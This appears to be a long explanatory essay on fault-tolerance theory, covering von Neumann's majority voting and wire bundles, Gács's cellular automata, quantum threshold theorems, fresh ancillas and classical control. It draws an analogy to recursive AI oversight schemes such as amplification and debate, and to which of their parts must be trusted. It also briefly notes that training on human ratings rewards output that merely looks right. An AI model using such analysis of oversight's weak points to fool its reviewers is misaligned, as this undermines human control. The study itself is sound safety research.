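# Components that fault-tolerance schemes must assume reliable, and their counterparts in AI oversight

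## What does a fault-tolerance theorem promise, and what does it assume?

A fault-tolerant system keeps giving correct results while some of its parts fail. Engineers achieve this with redundancy, having several parts do the same work so that the correct results outweigh the wrong ones. The mathematical theory deals with how much redundancy can achieve when every part is unreliable. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) posed this problem and gave a first answer. Later researchers studied the same problem in quantum computers and in grids of simple identical cells.

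Every proof in this field assumes that some part does not fail. AI safety researchers face a related problem when they ask how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. In one family of proposals, called recursive oversight, people supervise a strong AI system with the help of other AI systems that people supervised earlier in the same way. The comparison is an analogy, since no theorem about logic gates covers human judges or language models. But the theorems state exactly which parts had to be reliable, and that suggests which parts of an oversight scheme to examine more closely.

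### Three copies and a vote

A system can run three copies of a yes-or-no unit on the same input and accept the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p and the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² for small p. When p is 1%, the majority's error rate is about 0.03%, more than thirty times lower than that of a single unit.

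But the device that takes the vote can fail too. Suppose it reports the opposite of the true majority with probability v. The result is then wrong with probability about 3p² + v. With p = v = 1%, this comes to 1.03%, slightly worse than a single unit with no voting. The improvement came from assuming, without saying so, that v was zero. The voter was the trusted part, meaning a part that we assume never fails, or fails only within a stated bound.

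A second voter added to check the first can also fail. Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, pointed out that unreliable components would have to take the majority vote as well, so the designer needs votes on the votes, and so on. He called this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation. Von Neumann had described the same limit in circuits, where a machine that outputs its answer on one wire cannot be more reliable than the last gate, which produces that answer.

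Even a faulty vote can stop errors from accumulating. Von Neumann's example of accumulation is a one-bit memory, a gate that feeds its output back into its own input. If the gate flips the bit with probability ε in each cycle, the chance that it still holds the right value after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. At ε = 1%, that chance drops to about 57% after 100 cycles. Now suppose that three copies and a vote follow every step, and that the voters also fail at rate ε. An error probability of η before a step becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³) after it. Over many steps, the error probability settles near ε + 3ε², which is again 1.03% for ε = 1%, and stays there however long the machine runs. The argument works only for ε below 1/6, because above that rate the error probability drifts towards 50% whatever its starting value.

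A real circuit does worse, since some gates have to compute and cannot use their inputs for three lines that should agree. Von Neumann's full construction for this first scheme needs ε below 0.73% and leaves a final error of roughly 4ε. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) later worked out the exact limit for circuits in which each gate has an odd number of inputs and feeds only one other gate. Von Neumann's construction also triples in size with each further step in the longest chain of gates, so a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, far too many to build.

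### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second scheme removes the lone voter by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle means yes if nearly all its wires are on and no if nearly all are off. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The best cut-off he found was 7%, so a yes needs at least 93% of the wires on. No single gate can then spoil a signal, because each gate controls at most one wire in a bundle.

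To compute on bundles, the circuit uses N copies of each gate, and each copy takes one wire from every input bundle. Errors can add up in the process. With five-wire bundles and a majority gate, two inputs with one wrong wire each can produce an output with two wrong wires. The circuit therefore needs a restoring stage after each computing stage to push the bundle back towards all on or all off.

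The restoring stage consists of ordinary, unreliable gates. Each wire splits into three, a fixed scrambling of the connections mixes the copies, and N majority gates each vote on three of the mixed wires. If a fraction α of the incoming wires is wrong, a fraction of about 3α² − 2α³ comes out wrong, plus whatever the gates add through their own faults. If 10% of a bundle's wires are wrong, perfect gates would reduce that to 2.8%, and gates that fail 1% of the time would reduce it to 3.7%. A second pass through the faulty gates gives about 1.4%. The fraction of wrong wires therefore shrinks to about the gates' own fault rate, even though every voter is unreliable. The remaining errors do no harm because the signal tolerates 7% of its wires being wrong.

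Von Neumann did the calculations for NAND gates, which output no only when both inputs are yes (his text calls the operation the "Scheffer stroke"). If each gate fails with a probability of 1.07% or more, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level however thick the bundles are. Below that rate, the risk falls very quickly as the bundles get thicker. The following table shows his figures for the chance that one bundled NAND operation malfunctions when each gate fails 0.5% of the time. The right-hand column shows the values that the editor of the modern transcription got by recalculating them.

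| Wires per bundle | Von Neumann's value | Editor's recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Each original gate becomes 3N gates, with one layer to compute and two to restore. Summaries often give other figures. Shannon's review, for instance, describes a majority gate with a failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ at a redundancy of 60,000 to 1, whereas the lectures use NAND gates and give the figures in the last row of the table. Von Neumann estimated that a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors, and he called the method impractical with the components of his day. He only sketched the statistics, and he could only conjecture which scrambling of the wires would work.

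### The threshold theorem in plain words

Results of this kind are now called threshold theorems. Such a theorem states that, below some fixed fault rate greater than zero, enough redundancy makes a computation of any length as reliable as its builder wants.

The builder gets components of a fixed quality before learning how long the computation will be. Without redundancy, a chain of 1,000 steps with a fault rate of 1% per step runs without a fault only about once in 23,000 attempts. With redundancy, a longer computation needs only slightly thicker bundles, not better components. In the vacuum-tube example, bundles a quarter thicker make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Peter Gács's *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986) shows that, in general, a circuit of n perfect components turns into one of order n log n unreliable ones.

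Quantum computers have their own threshold theorem. *Level Reduction and the Quantum Threshold Theorem* (Aliferis, 2007) states that a noisy quantum computer can accurately and efficiently simulate any ideal one if the noise is only weakly correlated and its strength is below a critical value. A common proof uses codes nested inside codes. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Local Gates* describes the step from one level to the next. The procedures are designed so that one error at a higher level requires two errors at the level below, and those two can occur in only a fixed number of places. If C is the number of harmful pairs of places, an error rate of P at one level becomes at most about CP² at the next level up.

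If C were 100, for example, the threshold 1/C would be 1%. With an initial fault rate of 0.1%, successive levels would have error rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. With an initial rate of 2%, the bound would grow to 4% and then 16%, so each added level would make matters worse. The theorem's guarantee requires a fault rate below the threshold, but it also depends on other, less visible conditions.

### What the proofs exempt from failure

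Five things recur among the parts that fault-tolerance schemes assume to be reliable: fresh inputs, control, the wiring or rule, encoding and readout, and a bound on how faults occur. No scheme relies on all five equally.

Error correction needs fresh inputs because the disorder it removes has to go somewhere. A quantum computer moves it into ancillas, auxiliary qubits used to detect errors, and must keep replacing used ancillas with new ones in a known, nearly error-free state. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* (2013) lists this supply among the assumptions required for a threshold to exist.

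Control means deciding what to correct and when. In most quantum designs, an ordinary classical computer reads the error measurements, works out the corrections and schedules the operations. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* lists fast and reliable classical computation as a common assumption, and *Fault-tolerant quantum computation versus Gaussian noise* (2008) names "arbitrarily accurate" classical computation as one condition for a proven estimate of the threshold.

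The pattern of wires in von Neumann's circuit, rather than a controller, determines how it corrects errors, and his model assumes that the wires transmit signals instantly and without fault. Gács's central criticism was that von Neumann had to assume this intricate pattern of connections was immune to errors. A wire's noise can be counted as part of the fault rate of the gate that feeds it only if the wire is short. The scrambled connections cannot fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, takes it as natural that a wire's fault probability approaches 0.5 as the wire gets longer, where its output has nothing to do with its input.

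His alternative was the cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells, each of which updates its state from its own state and those of its neighbours by one fixed rule. It has no long wires to protect. According to Gács, the transition rule is the only ingredient of a uniform grid that faults cannot change. But the organisation that corrects errors then exists only as data in the cells, where faults can damage it, so he had to design one that repairs itself. An earlier one-dimensional memory by Tsirelson avoided this need by using three kinds of component, which changed over space and time according to what Gács calls a "grand plan not subject to errors". Across these schemes, the plan for error correction has moved from a controller to the wiring to the rule, but each scheme still has some plan that faults cannot change.

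Encoding and readout get less attention. Von Neumann's final answer is a bundle of perhaps 20,000 wires, and someone has to check whether more than 93% of them are on. If a single faulty gate did this, the error rate would rise back to that of the gate. Gács also assumes error-free encoding and decoding. He argues that decoding serves only to interpret the result for an outside observer, that one computation can pass its output to the next without decoding, and that his code is clearly too simple to be doing the computation itself. This seems right for everything that happens inside the machine, but the final output still needs a reliable reader.

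Finally, Gács assumes that faults are independent and transient, meaning that a component that breaks its rule at one step obeys it again at the next. He does not limit how a fault can change a cell's state. His 1986 proof needs slightly less than independence. It requires only that, for any k places and times, the probability of faults at all of them is at most pᵏ.

The example of three copies and a perfect voter shows why this bound matters. Suppose each copy still fails 1% of the time, but one in ten of its failures comes from a shared cause that hits all three at once. The vote is now wrong about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, and even a hundred copies would not bring it below 0.1%. This 0.1% is an error floor, the part of the error rate that redundancy cannot lower. The bound excludes this case because it allows all three copies to fail together at most once in a million trials.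 Von Neumann called his own version of the assumption, a constant fault probability, "unrealistic", because the true probability may depend on the inputs, on the past and on the individual gate.

Several of the assumptions behind the quantum threshold theorem can be relaxed. *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012), a sceptical review, treats the assumptions as axioms, including that qubits can be prepared on demand, that there are no systematic errors, and that qubits do not "leak" out of the two states that the computation uses. It complains that, apart from the assumption of uncorrelated noise, nobody had properly examined whether real devices can come close to meeting them. The complaint has some force as a point about physics, but the review overstates how strictly the theorem depends on these axioms. Aliferis had already proved a threshold theorem that allows leakage,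 and *Fault-tolerant quantum computation versus Gaussian noise* reports that slow measurements, or gates that act only on neighbouring qubits, do not lower the threshold drastically.

According to both that paper and *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead*, two requirements cannot be relaxed in this way: a supply of fresh qubits and parallel operation. Without parallel operation, some qubits wait so long for their turn that they gather more errors than the code can correct. The machine must be able to operate in parallel, but no part has to be faultless for it to do so.

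### Recursive oversight

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings, so that highly rated answers become more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards whatever looks right to them. For example, if an AI system rewrites 200,000 lines of a program overnight, a reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour needs 500 hours to read them all, and may still miss a flaw that takes special knowledge to see.

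Recursive oversight tries to extend human judgement in stages. Amplification combines many calls to a weaker overseer into a more capable overseer that is slower and more expensive. For example, a person who has to judge the rewritten program might split the task into questions about single modules and give these to AI assistants, which may split them again. The person then combines the answers. Together they can judge work that the person could not judge alone. Distillation then trains one fast model to imitate the amplified overseer. The new model becomes an assistant in the next round, where the tasks are harder.

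A person can split a question badly, an assistant can answer wrongly, or the distilled model can copy its teacher imperfectly. The next round builds on the result, mistakes included, much as a gate acts on whatever its input wires deliver. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a form of majority voting inside amplification to keep such mistakes from growing.

Another approach, debate, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. One system might claim that the new program is safe, and the other might reply that a particular function deletes a user's files when the disk is full. The judge then only has to settle the disputed point, not read all 200,000 lines. The hope is that a false claim has a weak spot, that the opponent can find it, and that a person can recognise it once the argument has narrowed far enough.

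## Why does a noisy computation need a steady supply of fresh bits?

Fresh inputs have the clearest justification of all the parts that fault-tolerance proofs assume reliable, because a theorem shows what happens without them. Error correction moves disorder into ancillas, and unless something removes it, it accumulates until the machine has no clean bits left.

In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (1996), Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues worked out how quickly this happens in machines that receive all their bits at the start, use only reversible gates and suffer noise at every step. Such a machine can compute for a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of its size. The result matters most for quantum computers, whose basic gates are all reversible.

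### The entropy argument

A gate is reversible if its outputs always determine its inputs. An AND gate is not reversible, because three pairs of inputs all give the output 0. Aharonov and colleagues use a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs, whose first output is the majority of the inputs. Suppose all three inputs should be 0 and at most one is wrong. The other two outputs then show which one was wrong: 11 for the first input, 10 for the second, 01 for the third, and 00 if all were right. The first output is now correct, but the gate has only moved the randomness to the other two outputs.

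Entropy measures this randomness in bits. It is zero for n bits in a known state, and n for n independent coin tosses. The proof tracks the difference, I = n − entropy, which Aharonov and colleagues call the information in the machine. For any given input, this information starts at n and reaches zero once every pattern of bits is equally likely.

Reversible gates leave I unchanged. If noise has left the machine in one of 1,000 possible states, each with its own probability, a reversible gate maps these to 1,000 distinct states with the same probabilities. Entropy depends only on these probabilities, so it stays the same.

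Noise lowers I. Suppose that at each step, noise replaces each bit with a fresh coin toss with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose first that an observer knows which bits were replaced. Those bits hold no information. If all the bits are put in a fixed order, the total entropy S is the sum of how unpredictable each bit was, before the noise, to someone who knew all the later ones. Each bit survives with probability 1 − p, and a surviving bit is at least as unpredictable as before, because there are fewer later bits to predict it from. The surviving bits therefore have an average entropy of at least (1 − p)S. Since there are (1 − p)n of them on average, they hold on average at most (1 − p)n − (1 − p)S = (1 − p)I bits of information.

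In reality, nobody knows which bits the noise replaced, and this ignorance can only add entropy. One step of noise therefore leaves at most (1 − p)I, and t steps leave at most

n(1 − p)ᵗ.

A single output bit cannot hold more information than the whole machine, so once the machine's total information is close to zero, the output is practically a coin toss, whatever the input was.

For a machine of a million bits with p = 1%, the bound falls below one bit after about 1,375 steps. For a machine ten times larger, this takes about 1,604 steps, only 229 more. Keeping the bound above one bit for 10,000 steps would require about 4 × 10⁴³ bits.

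Less than one bit of information might still be useful. Aharonov and colleagues call a circuit worthless if, for every input, its output is 0 at least 49% of the time and 1 at least 49% of the time. An output that close to a fair coin holds about 0.0003 bits of information, so the million-bit machine is certain to be worthless after about 2,186 steps. The limit is stricter for ordinary bits, because they show that I shrinks by a factor of (1 − p)² per step, compared with 1 − p for qubits. This halves the 1,375 steps to 688. No arrangement of gates can avoid the limit, since the proof holds even if a single gate can act on all the bits at once.

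In a footnote to *A lower bound on the space overhead of fault-tolerant quantum computation*, Fawzi, Müller-Hermes and Shayeghi (2022) report that the original proof included an incorrect proof of a key lemma, which they do not name, and that a later paper corrected it. The argument above, for ordinary bits, does not depend on the original proof, since it uses only standard properties of entropy.

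Aharonov and colleagues list several small changes to the theorem's setting that restore full computing power. One is to let new constant bits enter at later steps. Another is to allow gates with more outputs than inputs, which in effect create new bits. It also helps if noise affects only gates and not bits waiting on a wire, because a stock of zeros then stays clean until the computation uses it.

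The limit does not apply to von Neumann's circuits because they are not reversible. A NAND gate discards part of its input, and a wire that splits in three makes copies without using up any clean bits. Gács's cellular automata also discard information as they update, so a physical machine running them must get rid of heat. The theorem covers only bits under random noise, so it does not show whether an AI system trained only on its own outputs would decline in a similar way.

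### Living off a starting stock

A reversible machine could begin with a large stock of zeros to use later as ancillas. Noise also affects stored bits, but the machine can use some of the zeros to clean the others. Aharonov and colleagues divide the zeros into groups of three, apply the majority gate to each group and keep only the first output.

Suppose each bit is wrong with probability at most p before a step. Noise raises this to at most 2p, and the vote then reduces it to at most 3(2p)² + (2p)³. With p = 1%, the error rate rises to 2% and falls back to about 0.12%. The bits the machine keeps are clean again, but two thirds of the bits are now waste. To have one clean bit at step t, the machine must start with 3ᵗ zeros, which is 59,049 for step 10 and about 3.5 billion for step 20.

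Voting less often would make the stock last longer, but each vote would still use up two thirds of what remains. The number of steps the computation can run therefore grows only with the logarithm of the initial stock.

The same method can protect a whole computation. Each bit of a circuit with d steps is encoded as 3ᵈ copies. After each step, majority votes in groups of three cut the number of copies to a third, leaving one at the end. For ordinary reversible circuits, this construction matches the entropy bound. A noisy reversible machine whose size is limited to a fixed power of its input size can compute exactly those functions that ordinary circuits can compute in a logarithmic number of steps. For quantum circuits, Aharonov and colleagues left a gap between what they could build and what they could rule out.

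Voting works on ancillas because they are all supposed to be 0. It is not a good way to combine three copies of an arbitrary quantum state, so a quantum computer must first purify its ancillas and then use them in a proper error-correcting code.

### Noise that cools

*Quantum Refrigerator* (Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim, 2013) showed that some kinds of noise are much less harmful than others. It assumed perfect gates, no fresh qubits from outside, and the same independent noise on every qubit after each step. Under these assumptions, how long n qubits can keep computing depends on what the noise does to an idle qubit.

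| Kind of noise | What happens to an idle qubit | How long n qubits can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Depolarising | It becomes completely random | About log n steps |
| Dephasing | A definite 0 or 1 survives, but mixtures of the two lose their quantum character | About nᵇ steps on nᵃ qubits, if a + b is less than 1 |
| Amplitude damping | It relaxes towards one particular state that is not completely random | A number of steps exponential in n |

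Depolarising noise is the quantum version of the coin tosses in the entropy argument. It raises the entropy of every state that is not already completely random, so the logarithmic limit applies.

Under dephasing noise, a qubit set to 0 stays at 0, so ancillas prepared at the start stay usable until the machine needs them. If a machine has a million qubits and its error-corrected computation occupies 1,000 of them, the other 999,000 can supply 1,000 ancillas per step for 999 steps before they run out. Ben-Or and colleagues also prove that no design with n qubits can store even one unknown qubit for more than about n³ steps. The machine's entropy never falls under this noise and cannot exceed n bits, so a long enough computation must include a step at which entropy hardly rises. Under dephasing, so small a rise is possible only if the qubits have almost no quantum character left, and by then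 the stored qubit is lost.

Ben Or and colleagues consider dephasing with no other noise physically unlikely. But dephasing is the dominant source of error in many systems, so an early quantum computer might manage with only the ancillas it starts with.

Amplitude damping occurs, for instance, when a qubit loses energy to its surroundings and falls from 1 to 0. This is an error if the qubit was storing a 1. For a used ancilla full of random data, however, the same process is a partial reset, because the ancilla ends up in much the same state whatever it held before. Ben Or and colleagues use this to build a refrigerator into the computer, which has three parts:

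- The computing part runs an ordinary error-correcting scheme, as if someone were supplying fresh ancillas from outside.
- Used ancillas go to a storage area, where they sit untouched until the noise has brought them close to their resting state.
- The refrigerator takes groups of relaxed qubits from storage and concentrates their remaining randomness in all but one of them. The clean qubit goes to the computing part, and the others return to storage.

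The majority gate shows how the last part can work. Suppose a relaxed qubit has a 10% probability of being 1 instead of 0. As in von Neumann's bundles, one round of voting in threes cuts this to 2.8%, and a second to about 0.23%. The two rounds turn nine relaxed qubits into one fairly clean ancilla and eight waste qubits, which can relax again. Ben-Or and colleagues use a more general compression method based on the same principle.

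This does not break the second law of thermodynamics, because the entropy leaves through the noise into colder surroundings. The machine is closed only in the sense that it receives no fresh qubits from outside. Ben-Or and colleagues find that the surroundings can be very hot, as long as the resting state is not completely random, though a hotter environment requires a larger refrigerator that uses more resources. The strength of the noise is strictly limited, because it also affects the refrigerator's own gates.

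The design also works in a two-dimensional layout where gates act only on neighbouring qubits. Used ancillas leave the computing region along one lane, relax as they move, and return along another. It is unknown whether the design can work on a single line of qubits. Ben-Or and colleagues suspected that no machine of this kind could run for longer than an exponential time, but could not prove it. Fawzi and colleagues later proved this, and their limit holds even with perfect classical computation.

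### How many fresh qubits does a memory need?

If the noise does not cool the machine, fresh qubits have to come from outside. Baumann, Stein and Linnhoff-Popien calculate in *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (preprint, October 2026) that remembering an input for T steps under depolarising noise requires a number of fresh qubits per step that grows in proportion to log T. Each extra fresh qubit per step can therefore multiply the longest possible memory by a constant factor. Enlarging the rest of the machine does not raise this limit.

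Von Neumann had already shown, with his method of voting on copies, that a supply of this order is enough. The new result is a proof that no machine can work with a supply of smaller order.

Counting entropy cannot prove that a noisy computation needs fresh bits. Suppose a machine has a million qubits, of which 999,999 are completely random and one holds a stored bit. Its entropy is almost at the maximum, yet anyone who reads the right qubit recovers the bit perfectly. Baumann and colleagues therefore ask what it takes for the bit to survive the next round of noise. A bit without enough redundancy loses a fixed share of its readability at every step. To last longer, it must be stored as many copies that agree with each other, and this agreement is a form of order. Noise destroys order everywhere in the machine, and only fresh qubits add more.

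Suppose noise randomises each qubit with 10% probability per step. In the long run, the machine can then hold at most as much order as about 8.5 perfectly known qubits for each fresh qubit it receives per step. This limits how many copies of the bit can agree, and so how long the bit can last.

To show that memory can grow this fast, Baumann and colleagues designed a simple machine that stores several copies of one bit. At each step, it takes a majority vote among the copies, writes the result onto fresh ancilla qubits and discards the old copies. Two of the fresh qubits carry the instruction to keep the old bit or store a new one, so five fresh qubits per step support three copies. At the same noise level of 10%, this machine keeps the bit for over 300 steps. With 15 fresh qubits per step and 13 copies, it keeps the bit for over two million. Without the votes, the same copies preserve the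 bit for at most 53 steps, only ten more than a single unrepaired qubit.

These figures use a generous definition of remembering. After 300 steps with five fresh qubits, or two million with 15, someone who reads one of the copies would guess the bit correctly only about 50.5% of the time. The signal falls to half its initial strength much sooner, after 47 and about 338,000 steps respectively. By either measure, the memory's duration rises very steeply with the number of fresh qubits.

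Fresh qubits do not help unless the machine uses them for repair. Baumann and colleagues also simulated eight-qubit machines with random connections and no error correction. When they replaced four qubits per step instead of one, the average memory fell from 18 steps to 8, because each replacement erased useful information. It fell to 6 steps when the additional qubits were clean zeros that carried no new input.

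They also compared an outside supply of fresh qubits with a refrigerator, which uses relaxation noise instead. In their example, a machine that relies on relaxation needs 1,010 qubits to bring the risk of losing a bit below one in a million per step. A machine with no relaxation that receives 17 fresh qubits per step gets below that risk with 32 qubits.

The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, helped check its derivations. But its results agree with the older theory where the two overlap. With no fresh qubits, its method gives the same logarithmic limit as the 1996 paper by a different route.

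The proof is much more informative about how memory grows than about how long a particular machine can remember. With five fresh qubits per step, the upper limit is more than 2⁴⁷⁰ steps, while the example achieves about 300. The result also assumes that noise is independent across qubits and across steps. If each qubit suffered the same error at every step, two successive errors could cancel, and the stored bit would reappear every second step. The model also excludes classical feedback, where an ordinary computer stores measurement results and uses them to choose later operations. Such a computer gives the machine another place to put its entropy, and Baumann and colleagues note that this can lift the limit.

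### How clean does a fresh ancilla have to be?

A fresh ancilla does not have to be perfect. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation versus Gaussian noise* counts qubit preparation among the operations that may fail, along with gates, measurements and waiting. Preparation errors are acceptable as long as the fault rate stays below the threshold. Ben Or and colleagues similarly say that each ancilla should come from an independent process and differ from a perfect 0 by less than the threshold value. The ancillas from their refrigerator are not quite independent, but storing them longer weakens the remaining correlations as much as necessary.

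Whether fresh qubits err independently can matter more than how often they err. The memory with 15 fresh qubits per step loses half its signal in about 338,000 steps. If each fresh qubit starts in the wrong state 1% of the time, independently of the others, this half-life drops to about 111,000 steps, but two more copies would more than restore it.

Now suppose that preparation is perfect except for one step in a thousand, when all the ancillas start in the wrong state together. Each ancilla is now wrong only 0.1% of the time, a tenth as often as before. But when the ancillas are wrong, the machine writes the opposite of the stored bit onto every copy, and the next vote can't detect the error because all the copies agree. The half-life falls to about 346 steps, and adding more copies cannot raise it.

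What happens to ancillas after use is just as important, because they carry away the record of past errors. If the memory machine reused its old copies as ancillas without resetting them, their errors would pass straight into the new copies. A fresh ancilla is therefore useful because of five properties, and purity is only part of the first:

- It starts in a known state, apart from a small error. Otherwise the machine could not tell the trace of an error from whatever the ancilla held before.
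- Its errors are independent of the errors already in the machine and of those in other ancillas.
- New ancillas keep arriving during the computation. Under depolarising noise, a stock prepared at the start goes bad while it waits, however clean it was.
- Used ancillas leave the machine or go through a complete reset. With unlimited space, the machine could set them aside and never touch them again, but a machine of fixed size has to clear them out to make room.
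- Enough ancillas arrive at every step. A single stored bit needs a number that grows with log T, while a full quantum computation may need as many ancillas per step as it has physical qubits. If they arrive too slowly, errors build up faster than the machine can remove them.

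## How far does quantum error correction depend on perfect classical control?

Fresh ancillas carry away the record of an error. In most quantum designs, a classical computer then interprets that record and chooses a correction, and the proofs usually assume that it makes no mistakes and takes no time. A threshold theorem requires a supply of fresh qubits, but it does not require perfect control. Designs without perfect control need more qubits, tolerate less noise, or both, and the ones described here still follow a plan that faults cannot change.

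### One correction cycle

Steane's code, one of the examples in Aliferis's thesis, stores one qubit of data, called the logical qubit, in seven physical qubits. It corrects both bit flips, which exchange 0 and 1, and phase flips, which ordinary bits cannot have. The code has three checks for each kind of error. Each bit-flip check tests whether an odd number of qubits in a group of four have flipped. The three groups are qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7; qubits 2, 3, 6 and 7; and qubits 1, 3, 5 and 7. The results reveal errors without revealing the stored data, which measuring the qubits directly would destroy.

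A correction cycle has four steps:

1. The machine lets ancillas interact with the data qubits and then measures the ancillas. The outcomes form the syndrome, with 0 for each check that passes and 1 for each that fails. If qubit 5 has flipped, the syndrome is 101.
2. The machine sends the syndrome to a classical computer.
3. The computer infers the most likely error, a task known as decoding. In this code, the syndrome is simply the number of the faulty qubit in binary, and 101 is 5.
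4. The machine flips qubit 5 back, or the computer records the flip and allows for it later.

If the last bit of the syndrome changes on its way to the computer, the computer receives 100 and flips qubit 4. Qubits 4 and 5 are then both wrong. The next syndrome arrives correctly as 001, so the computer flips qubit 1. Qubits 1, 4 and 5 are now all wrong, but every check passes because flipping these three together turns a stored 0 into a stored 1. If qubit 5 had been correct at the start, the same change to the syndrome would have caused only one wrong flip, which the next cycle would have repaired.

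Fault-tolerant designs can guard against misread checks by measuring each check several times before acting. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead*, the number of rounds equals the code's distance, the smallest number of qubits that an error must affect to change the stored data unnoticed. Steane's code has a distance of three. The decoder then looks for the smallest set of faults, counting both qubit errors and misread checks, that explains the whole record. It can usually identify a misread check because the misreading appears in only one round, while a flipped qubit affects the same checks in every later round.

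The following table shows where a classical mistake can do harm.

| Stage | Possible mistake | Effect | Usual assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring checks | An outcome is wrong | Repeated rounds expose it if such mistakes are rare enough | Can fail, below a constant rate |
| Storing and sending outcomes | Bits change or disappear | One changed bit looks like a misread check, but losing the record leaves the decoder nothing to work with | Never fails |
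| Decoding | The computer miscalculates | The "correction" adds errors and may change the stored data | Never fails and takes no time |
| Correcting | The machine flips the wrong qubit, or the computer's note of an earlier flip changes | A new error appears, and a wrong note about a logical qubit can invert the final answer | The flip can fail, but the note cannot |
| Scheduling | Gates act at the wrong time or on the wrong qubits | Many qubits may go wrong together | Never fails |

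Even a perfect computer can choose the wrong correction when too many faults coincide, and the proofs include this in the final error rate. But they assume that the computer always runs its program correctly. A malfunction would be dangerous because the computer controls many qubits at once. One bad instruction could flip qubits 1, 4 and 5 together, whereas independent noise with a fault rate of 1% would do this about once in a million steps. Similarly, a single flaw in an automatic grader or proof checker used throughout an AI training run could cause many errors.

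### What the threshold theorem needs

Aliferis lists three assumptions as necessary for proving the threshold theorem: weak noise that rarely affects many qubits together, a lasting supply of fresh ancillas, and parallel gates. He does not list reliable classical computation, although his error correction also measures a syndrome and then reverses the error it indicates. The main result of *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* requires fast and reliable classical computation. A threshold exists without it, but the number of physical qubits per logical qubit then grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. In principle, a designer can also build the controller from noisy parts, using the kind of redundancy von Neumann described, but must then count those parts in the overhead.

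### Moving the cost to a classical computer

With perfect classical control, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit can stay constant. Daniel Gottesman proved this in the constant-overhead paper for computations whose length is at most a fixed power of the number of logical qubits. Most earlier schemes protected each logical qubit separately, using from hundreds to billions of physical qubits for each. Gottesman's scheme stores many logical qubits in one block. If a fraction R of the block's capacity holds data, a large enough computation needs only slightly more than 1/R physical qubits per logical qubit. The codes must be sparse, with each check covering a small, fixed number of qubits and each qubit belonging to a small, fixed number of checks, which keeps the ancillas for each check simple.

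Suppose a block of 10,000 physical qubits holds 1,000 logical ones and has a distance of 100. It has 9,000 checks, and measuring each 100 times produces 900,000 classical bits for a single correction. The overhead excludes both these bits and the computer that processes them. Gottesman says he is willing to "outsource" some of the overhead to classical bits.

Quantum fault tolerance can appear to need less redundancy than classical fault tolerance because the quantum machine is assumed to have a perfect classical computer to help it, not because of quantum mechanics itself. When Gottesman wrote, every known scheme for building a reliable classical computer from noisy parts, without such help, needed more redundancy as the computation grew.

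This assumption is reasonable in engineering, since classical bits are far cheaper than qubits, but it is very strong mathematically. A classical computer that takes no time could simulate the entire quantum computation, making the qubits unnecessary. Gottesman avoids this problem by promising to use unlimited classical computation only for decoding. He needed it there because some of the codes known at the time had no efficient decoder. Fawzi and colleagues report that a 2018 paper found that quantum expander codes have the properties his proof requires.

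### What perfect control cannot do

Fawzi and colleagues asked how many qubits a machine needs when everything except the noise is as favourable as possible. In their model, the machine can apply any quantum operation at each step and bring in fresh qubits at any time. Classical computation is free, unlimited and perfect. Noise acts independently on every qubit after each step, but never on classical bits. Even so, a general fault-tolerance scheme needs at least this many physical qubits:

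max(n/Q, α log T)

Here n is the number of logical qubits, T is the number of steps, and α is a positive constant that depends only on the noise. Q is the quantum capacity of the noise, the largest number of logical qubits per physical qubit that a code can reliably carry through one round of that noise.

If Q is 0.5, for example, 1,000 logical qubits need at least 2,000 physical ones. If Q is zero, no number of physical qubits is enough. This happens when depolarising noise randomises each qubit with a probability above one third.

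The other term, α log T, grows very slowly. For depolarising noise that randomises each qubit with 1% probability, the formula for α implies that each additional physical qubit raises the limit on T by a factor of about 18,000. Three physical qubits would satisfy this part of the bound for a trillion steps, although no three-qubit code comes close to that. The bound proves that the number of physical qubits must eventually grow with the length of the computation, but it gives little idea of how many a real machine needs. It is compatible with Gottesman's result because it rules out constant overhead only for computations whose length grows faster than exponentially with the number of qubits.

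A machine with perfect classical memory can trivially store an ordinary bit for any length of time. It measures the bit at the first step, records the result and reads it out at the end. This does not work for a qubit in an unknown state, because measuring it gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the rest of the state. The machine can prepare a new qubit that matches the result, but it cannot recreate the original from that one bit.

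The proof derives a limit from this difference by using entanglement, a connection between qubits that classical messages cannot create. In the proof, two identical machines each store one half of an entangled pair. Noise that randomises a qubit with 1% probability is equivalent to leaving it alone 98.5% of the time and applying an operation that breaks all its entanglement the other 1.5%. If each machine has three physical qubits, this operation hits all six in a given step with a probability of about 1 in 90 billion. That probability never falls, and once all six have been hit, neither fresh qubits nor perfect records can restore the entanglement. The entanglement must therefore fade over a long enough run, and a machine that loses it cannot be preserving every possible state of a qubit.

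### When the decoder is too slow
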